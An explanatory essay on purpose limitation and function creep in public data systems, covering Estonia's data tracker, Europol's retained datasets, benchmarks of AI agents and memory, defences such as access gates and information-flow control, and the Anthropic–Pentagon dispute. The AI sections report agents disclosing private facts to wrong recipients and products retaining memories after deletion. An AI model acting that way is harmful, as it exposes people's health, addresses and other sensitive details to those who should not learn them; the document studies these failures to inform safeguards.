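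People who checked their histories found queries they couldn't explain, such as doctors opening their records when they hadn't had a recent appointment. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reports that state information systems had sent these queries automatically and illegally. Many institutions' systems used only a broad query, and hundreds of companies and institutions had this kind of access. An individual who passed on such data could be fined €1,200, and a company or institution €32,000.

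This is good evidence that a tracker can reveal breaches that agencies have missed. It also shows that function creep can happen without a curious official, since the software was requesting data by default. But the tracker can be hard to interpret. The University of Tartu's *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, an outline for a research project, points out that people may be unable to see which fields were queried, whether an employee or a system made the query, or why. Without those details, a patient can't tell whether a doctor was prying or a program was badly designed. Someone with no digital prescriptions may not see prescription queries at all, even though an empty result also reveals something about her health.

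Estonia has also had a scandal over officials looking at people's bank accounts without authorisation. The Financial Intelligence Unit suspended its queries and the justice ministry planned an audit, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. The unit had also proposed a central "super-database". Ülle Madise, the Chancellor of Justice, warned that a law creating it might be unconstitutional, and argued that personal data should stay decentralised for privacy and security. The bank queries show that decentralised data can still be misused, but a central copy would have let officials search many more records at once.

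### Europol's backlog

Even the strongest deletion rule can fail if the law changes before the data is deleted. Europol, the EU's police agency, receives large datasets from national police forces. Its 2016 regulation let it process data only about people with a clear link to crime, such as suspects and witnesses. Europol often couldn't tell who had such a link until it had sorted the data. It kept some unsorted datasets for years, and the dispute that followed was about storage rather than machine learning.

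The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU bodies handle personal data, opened an inquiry in April 2019 and reprimanded Europol in September 2020. Europol then moved the unsorted datasets to a separate, secure environment. The EDPS (2022) explained that this reduced the risk to innocent people but didn't make it lawful to keep their data.

On 3 January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to erase any dataset it had not sorted within six months of receiving it. This deadline applied to datasets received from 4 January onwards, and Europol had twelve months to sort older ones. The EDPS considered six months long enough to extract anything investigators needed. It had no power to fine Europol for disobeying.

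An amended Europol regulation took effect on 28 June 2022, before any of these deadlines had passed. Wahl (2023) reports in *General Court* that two of the regulation's articles let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had already sent. The EDPS sued the European Parliament and the Council of the EU in September 2022. It argued that the articles undermined legal certainty and threatened its independence, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*.

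The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2023 because the articles did not directly affect the legal situation of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) itself (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor*, 2023). An advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice, disagreed (Riehle, *AG*), but on 17 November 2026 the Court of Justice also ruled against the EDPS. Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, attributes this to the regulator's limited mandate, since it is not one of the EU's constitutional bodies.

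The judges did not decide whether the amendment was lawful or whether keeping the data respected fundamental rights. They reasoned that the EDPS had formally lost none of its powers. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, objects that this reasoning does not address the complaint, which was that the amendment had made an existing order ineffective in practice. This is a persuasive description of what happened, but a legislature must be able to change a rule that a regulator enforces. Elected politicians passed the amendment openly and attached conditions to it, so it is a poor example of function creep as Koops defines it. The years when Europol kept the data without permission are a better example.

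More recently, in November 2026, the EDPS was examining press reports that a Europol system for digital evidence kept poor records of who opened sensitive files and what administrators did. Oren notes in *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (2026) that the inquiry has not established any new violation and that Europol rejects the allegations. In June, the European Commission had proposed expanding Europol's powers again. Bellaert complains in *With greater power comes no extra accountability* (2026) that the proposal doesn't close the existing gaps in Europol's accountability.

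### When the owner can change the rules

A purpose check enforces whatever purposes its owner enters. If a minister tells a benefits agency to add "immigration" to the labels on its address file, the software will enforce the new rule as reliably as the old one. Technical limits are therefore more useful against staff who exceed their authority and programs that request too much data than against the people who set that authority.

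Purpose labels can still make a change of purpose harder to hide. Function creep often proceeds through small steps that no one has to announce, but someone has to enter a new label on a particular date. The agency can publish every change and require signatures from an independent reviewer and each body that supplied the data. A later government could abolish those requirements, but it would have to do so openly.

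The designs also differ in how much work it takes to reverse them. The owner of a central store can open it to a new user by changing a setting. If the records are in ten separate databases, ten bodies may have to agree. If two agencies used private set intersection and kept only the matches, they would have no combined file to open and would have to run a new comparison.

Deletion is the hardest limit to reverse. If Europol had erased the unsorted datasets by June 2022, there would have been nothing left for the new law to authorise. The twelve months allowed for deleting the old datasets were reasonable given the large backlog, but they also gave legislators time to act. An agency that wants its promise to survive a change of government should therefore collect only the data it needs and delete it as soon as it has served its purpose.

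## Limiting AI agents and trained models

A database can check a query's purpose only if somebody has defined that purpose in advance. This is difficult with a general-purpose AI agent because users set its tasks as they go. Suppose a benefits agency gives caseworkers an agent that can read case files, email and calendars, and can send messages. A caseworker asks it to prepare a claimant's appeal, then to arrange a meeting with her landlord. The agency could not have listed every such task when it bought the software, so it probably declared a purpose like "casework", which excludes very little.

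*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) points out that no one can know in advance which documents an agent will open. Suppose an agent is handling a claimant's appeal and also writing to her landlord. It may properly read her medical notes for the appeal. A purpose check on the database would allow this, but could not stop the agent from mentioning her illness to the landlord. Limits on an agent therefore have to cover what it sends, and to whom, as well as what it reads.

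Memory adds to the problem, because an agent can carry a fact into an unrelated task weeks later. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They told each product about invented people with unusual details, then asked questions to find out what it had kept. On average, the memories visible to users revealed about 20% less than the products had stored. All five still disclosed some details after the researchers deleted everything. In a trial with email, Gemini leaked stored facts to an outside recipient at a rate of 31.9%. These are consumer products, and users can usually switch memory off. An agency that leaves it on should test deletion by planting some facts, deleting them and asking for them again, because an empty memory list does not prove that they are gone.

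### Testing whether models respect context

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early test of contextual integrity for language models. Its easier questions resemble Martin and Nissenbaum's surveys, and its hardest task is to summarise a meeting. In one example, colleagues discuss Kate's health before she arrives and agree to keep it between themselves. They also mention that little funding is left. The summary goes to everyone, so it should include the funding but not Kate's health. GPT-4 revealed such secrets 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although they were instructed to protect privacy.

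Those models are obsolete, but later ones have also been better at judging information flows than at handling them. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that GPT-4o correctly judged 96% of short descriptions of someone sharing an image. But when it acted as an agent in situations where sharing was wrong, it leaked private visual information 90% of the time.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that remember a lot about a person reveal facts where they don't belong. They invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each and had eight models write messages for them. For example, one man's high blood pressure belongs in a message to his doctor but not in one to his financial adviser, while his income belongs only in the message to the adviser. Each model wrote every message five times, and a fact counted as leaked if it ever appeared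 where it should not. When GPT-5 wrote each message once, it leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote each message five times, the figure rose to 25.1%. Small risks add up over many messages. If a model has a 2% chance of revealing a fact in each letter, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 letters is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. GPT-5 also supplied the labels for what was proper to share, which may make its score look better than it should.

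*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 office-work scenarios, normally with four facts that the recipient needed and four that the agent should withhold. Depending on the model, between 15.8% and 50.9% of the messages contained something sensitive. Agents leaked more when writing to a superior than when writing to junior staff. When users listed sources for GPT-5 to consult without first removing sensitive ones, its violation rate nearly doubled and it left out more of the necessary facts.

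Two tests from October 2026 used newer models and let agents work across several programs. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on the 936 tasks in AgentCIScope. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and the agent adds details from a background check to its message to the hiring manager. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on PrivacyBench, which contains 986 sequences of about six tasks each. New emails and notes arrive between tasks, so the agent gradually learns more about everyone involved.

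| Test | Model | Leaks | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMemories | GPT-4o | 14.8% of facts | 44% of needed facts shared |
| CIMemories | Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% of facts | 58% of needed facts shared |
| CI-Work | DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% of messages | 53% of needed facts shared |
| CI-Work | GPT-5 | 27.8% of messages | 93% of needed facts shared |
| CI-Work | Grok-3 | 50.9% of messages | 95% of needed facts shared |
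| AgentCIScope | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 32.5% of tasks | 97% of tasks completed |
| AgentCIScope | Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit | 94.4% of tasks | 99% of tasks completed |
| PrivacyBench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% of tasks | Average score of 0.97 out of 1 |
| PrivacyBench | Kimi K2 | 31.9% of tasks | Average score of 0.89 out of 1 |

In the older tests, the models that leaked least also left out much of what the recipient needed. Newer agents nearly always finish the task, so an agency cannot find leaks by looking for failed tasks. In PrivacyBench, at least 85% of each model's leaks occurred in tasks it completed successfully.

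Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest leak rate in AgentCIScope but the lowest in PrivacyBench. This is partly because Guo and colleagues reworded their tasks to tempt agents into oversharing, then kept only those that had made another agent leak. Their figures are useful for comparing agents, but greatly overstate how often leaks would occur in ordinary work. Another Gemini model judged the answers in PrivacyBench and could have favoured its own family. Even a modest leak rate matters over a long job. If each task had a 10.5% chance of a leak, only about half of six-task sequences would finish without one, and Staab and colleagues found that 52.9% did.

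### Whether stronger models leak less

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models leak less. With the same agent software, Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of AgentCIScope tasks and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in 49.4%. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gave eight open models scenarios in which one record concerns several people, such as a group photo or a shared calendar. Larger models were better at judging whether sharing it was appropriate. But among the three sizes of GPT-4.1 in CI-Work, the larger ones leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models often overlooked the sensitive details in long documents, so they had less to leak.

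How often an agent leaks information also depends on the software around the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked information in 43.6% of AgentCIScope's tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code. An agency should therefore test the exact combination of model and software it plans to use. Agents also protected obvious secrets best, leaking 17% of credit card details but 85% of personal preferences. A preference can be just as revealing in a government file, for example if a claimant asks for a female interviewer because of past abuse.

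### From office tasks to government data

The recent tests use invented people and records, and language models wrote most of the scenarios and judged most of the answers. They show that an agent can do its job well and still reveal a fact to someone who should not know it, but not how often this would happen in a benefits agency. Statutes may require an agency to make a disclosure that looks improper to an outsider, or forbid one that looks harmless. An agency's case files are also much longer than a handful of office notes, and GPT-5 broke the rules more often when Fu and colleagues gave it more facts to sort through.

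These tests also assume that the user's request is legitimate and the agent overshares by accident, but function creep often starts with an improper request. If an official tells the agent to list claimants who may be in the country unlawfully, the claimants' data has been put to a secondary use even if the agent sends the list to nobody else.

Fu and colleagues warn against applying their results to particular legal rules without further checks. An agency can write its own version of such a test, using the types of letter and recipient it actually deals with, and have staff who know the law mark what each recipient may learn. The test should include some requests that the agent ought to refuse.

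### Instructions, planning and training

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to protect privacy. In PrivacyBench, this instruction changed the share of clean tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked as often as before but did less useful work. Results were better in CI-Work, where an instruction to withhold sensitive information cut GPT-5's violations from 27.8% to 21.3% of messages. However, the share of needed facts that GPT-5 passed on also fell, from 93% to 81%.

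Staab and colleagues developed a more thorough method, called PrivacyFlow, which makes the agent plan before it acts:

1. It rates how sensitive the requested information is and looks for facts that would move from one setting to another.
2. It lists each fact it intends to use, where the fact came from, why someone collected it and what each recipient already knows.
3. It works out what each recipient could infer from the message.
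4. It compares each flow with the norms of the original setting.
5. It goes ahead, removes some details, refuses or asks the user.

PrivacyFlow cut the number of tasks with leaks by 53–80%, depending on the model. The average usefulness score fell from 0.97 to 0.94 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.90 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4 asked the user for a decision in 89% of tasks. Another model played the user and accepted most plans. A busy official might well do the same out of habit.

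PrivacyFlow's failures show how hard it is to judge what to share. One agent sent a full street address to someone who only needed to confirm a postal code. Another treated a customs broker's broad request for technical specifications as permission to send a secret formula. A third wrote only "medical hardship", but the recipient was a hospital the person owed money to, which could look up the details. PrivacyFlow also leaves the final decision to a model, since no separate software stops the agent from departing from its plan.

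Developers can instead train a model to reason about context. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes rewarding a model for disclosing what a task requires and withholding the rest. Training on about 700 invented examples substantially reduced improper disclosures on the PrivacyLens test without making the model less useful. But later training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data, for instance to improve its helpfulness, can make it more likely to disclose information in the wrong context. In one example, a model mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own letters should therefore retest how the model handles personal information.

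### Limits that the model cannot override

A more reliable approach is to control access outside the model. In the Privacy Conductor design, a gate made of ordinary software stands between the agent and the documents. Each document is labeled with its sensitivity level and the roles allowed to see it. When a nurse asks the agent about a patient, the gate checks that nurses may see this type of document and that the patient is assigned to her. The agent receives only the documents that pass. The gate ignores the wording of the request, so a clever prompt or an urgent tone can't change the result.

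Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on all 2,520 combinations of 24 fictional people and 105 clinic documents, and it followed the policy each time. Fixed rules should do this, so the more informative experiment had language models write the labels. Seven configurations chose the right sensitivity level for 78–86% of documents, but the right list of permitted roles for only 23–80%. Using their labels, the gate released between 9 and 64 documents that the policy would have withheld, and refused between 26 and 100 legitimate requests. When the models labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed.

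Some of the disagreements may be matters of opinion, because the researchers wrote the policy themselves, but that does not explain why individual models gave inconsistent answers. A diagnosis in a document shows that it is medical, but not which nurses should see it. An accountable official should therefore decide who may read a document, though a model can draft its description.

The gate controls what the agent reads but not what it does next. A caseworker may be allowed to see a claimant's new address, while the violent former partner whom the agent is emailing must never learn it. Information-flow control addresses this by making restrictions travel with the data, much as Meta's Policy Zones do:

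1. The address enters the agent's workspace with the label "case team only".
2. The agent drafts an email using the case file, and the software gives the draft the labels of all the data that went into it.
3. When the agent tries to send the email, the software compares the labels with the recipient and blocks it.

Two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, use versions of this idea. Here too, restrictions can spread too far. If the agent reads the whole file first, the software may block every email it writes, even one that does not contain the address. A remedy is to have a separate program extract only the meeting's date and place, and let the agent draft the email from those.

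The agency in the example could set up fixed templates for common tasks, each with its own data fields and recipients, and require a caseworker's approval for anything else. It could also clear the agent's memory after each task. These limits would make the agent less flexible, but the agency could then name a purpose for most of what the agent does.

### Binding a model to its purpose

Controls on an agent's data do not cover what a model has already learned in training. In heise online's *AI models*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier discuss an AI model trained on patients' data to detect depression from a person's voice. Doctors could use it to improve diagnosis, but an employer could also use it to reject job applicants. The interview mentions a company that already sells software for recognising depressed applicants by their voices.

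The GDPR's purpose limitation is poorly suited to controlling how trained models are reused. For example, a hospital might collect voice recordings to improve psychiatric care. The GDPR restricts how the recordings are used while they are personal data. But if the hospital trains a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) contain no information that identifies a patient, the GDPR doesn't cover the weights, so the hospital can sell them. The GDPR applies again when an employer uses the model to analyse a job applicant's voice, but the hospital's promise to its patients doesn't protect her, because she was never one of them. She could refuse consent, but she might then not get the job.

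Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Under a similar rule for anonymised datasets, anyone who trains a model on one would have to trace its origin and prove its original purpose. Developers would also have to register a model with a supervisory authority if others could reuse it in high-risk ways. The hospital could then share its detector with another clinic but not with an employer or an insurer.

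The proposal would also restrict public bodies that share models instead of records. For example, a benefits agency could train a model on fraud investigations and give it to the immigration service, which could use it to rank visa applicants. A table of data flows between the two agencies would be empty because no claimant's file would move. The immigration service would still be using what the benefits agency had learned from its claimants.

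One objection is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Its developers train it on billions of web pages that people wrote for many different reasons, so a recipe posted for cooks may help train a model that drafts tax letters. A strict reading of the proposal would forbid most such models, but defining the purpose as broadly as "assisting users" would allow almost everything. The proposal is also unclear, because its definition of the rule requires the same purpose but a later passage on training data allows compatible ones. Allowing compatible purposes would bring back the disputes about compatibility under the GDPR.

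Limits on trained models are also hard to enforce. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy that nobody can recall. Ruschemeier told heise online that models are easier to regulate than datasets because they require infrastructure. That is true of the largest models, but a voice classifier could run on an ordinary laptop. A company could also build the classifier into a hiring system that never displays a diagnosis, so an inspector would have to examine the system's components to find it.

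The rule would also prevent some useful work. A crisis line might use the hospital's model to notice callers who need urgent help, or researchers might build on it to detect Parkinson's disease. The hospital could allow these uses by declaring "medical care" as the purpose, but it would then need to decide whether an employer's health check counts.

These objections are strongest for general-purpose models. The proposal is more workable for a model that predicts one sensitive fact, particularly when a public body trains it on records that people had to provide. Such a body knows why it collected the data, can keep the model on its own computers, and can let others submit cases for approved uses without giving them the model's weights.

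### The AI Act and orders to delete models

The EU's AI Act also relies on purpose, but on the "intended purpose" of a system, which it defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions stated in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions. If someone changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the Act treats them as its provider, with duties such as managing risks, documenting the system and enabling human oversight.

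Selecting job applicants is a high-risk use, so an employer who turned the hospital's detector into a hiring tool would take on these duties. The Act would not forbid the change merely because patients had provided their recordings for another reason. It requires the new use to be safe and properly documented, whereas Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier ask whether the use is faithful to the original purpose. The Act does ban systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, but lawyers could dispute whether depression is an emotion. As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, possibly until December 2027.

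Regulators can also order a company to delete a model built on misused data. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photos to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The settlement required it to delete the wrongly kept photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The FTC imposed similar terms on the diet company WW in 2022, over children's data, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over facial recognition in its shops. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that regulators may order a developer to delete a model trained on unlawfully processed data.

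Such an order removes the reason to break the rules, because a company that had to delete only the data could keep the valuable product it made from them. But the order comes after the model has been in use, and it requires a breach of the law. If the hospital trained its detector lawfully and then sold it to an employer, a regulator might have no grounds for deletion. An agency can comply with an order only if it has recorded which datasets went into each model and which later models it built from that model.

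### When the supplier sets the limits

AI companies can restrict how customers use their products, but they may struggle to find out how customers are using them. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It acted on an investigation by the Guardian rather than on its own monitoring. The newspaper had reported that the unit used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale.

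Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in 2026 over whether a supplier may set such limits for a government. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its Claude models ran on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

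Anthropic's argument about surveillance was essentially about data fusion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, and can do this for huge numbers of people. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with this, so a promise to act lawfully was not enough.

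The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal, and that a private company should not dictate how the military operates. The point about authority is serious because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's managers, who could also change their own rules, and because a commander needs to know that a tool will stay available during an operation. But "all lawful purposes", like an American routine use that allows any lawful government function, adds no limits to those already in the law, and Anthropic was worried about gaps in the law.

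Amodei refused the demand on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar it from military contracts. OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but said the contract excluded mass domestic surveillance. After criticism, it added wording against deliberately using its systems to monitor Americans, including through personal data bought from companies.

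Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend a separate designation under another statute while it considered the case. After these interim rulings, Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Neither ruling gave suppliers a right to impose limits on a government. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude, so it could avoid Anthropic's restrictions by switching to a less restrictive supplier.
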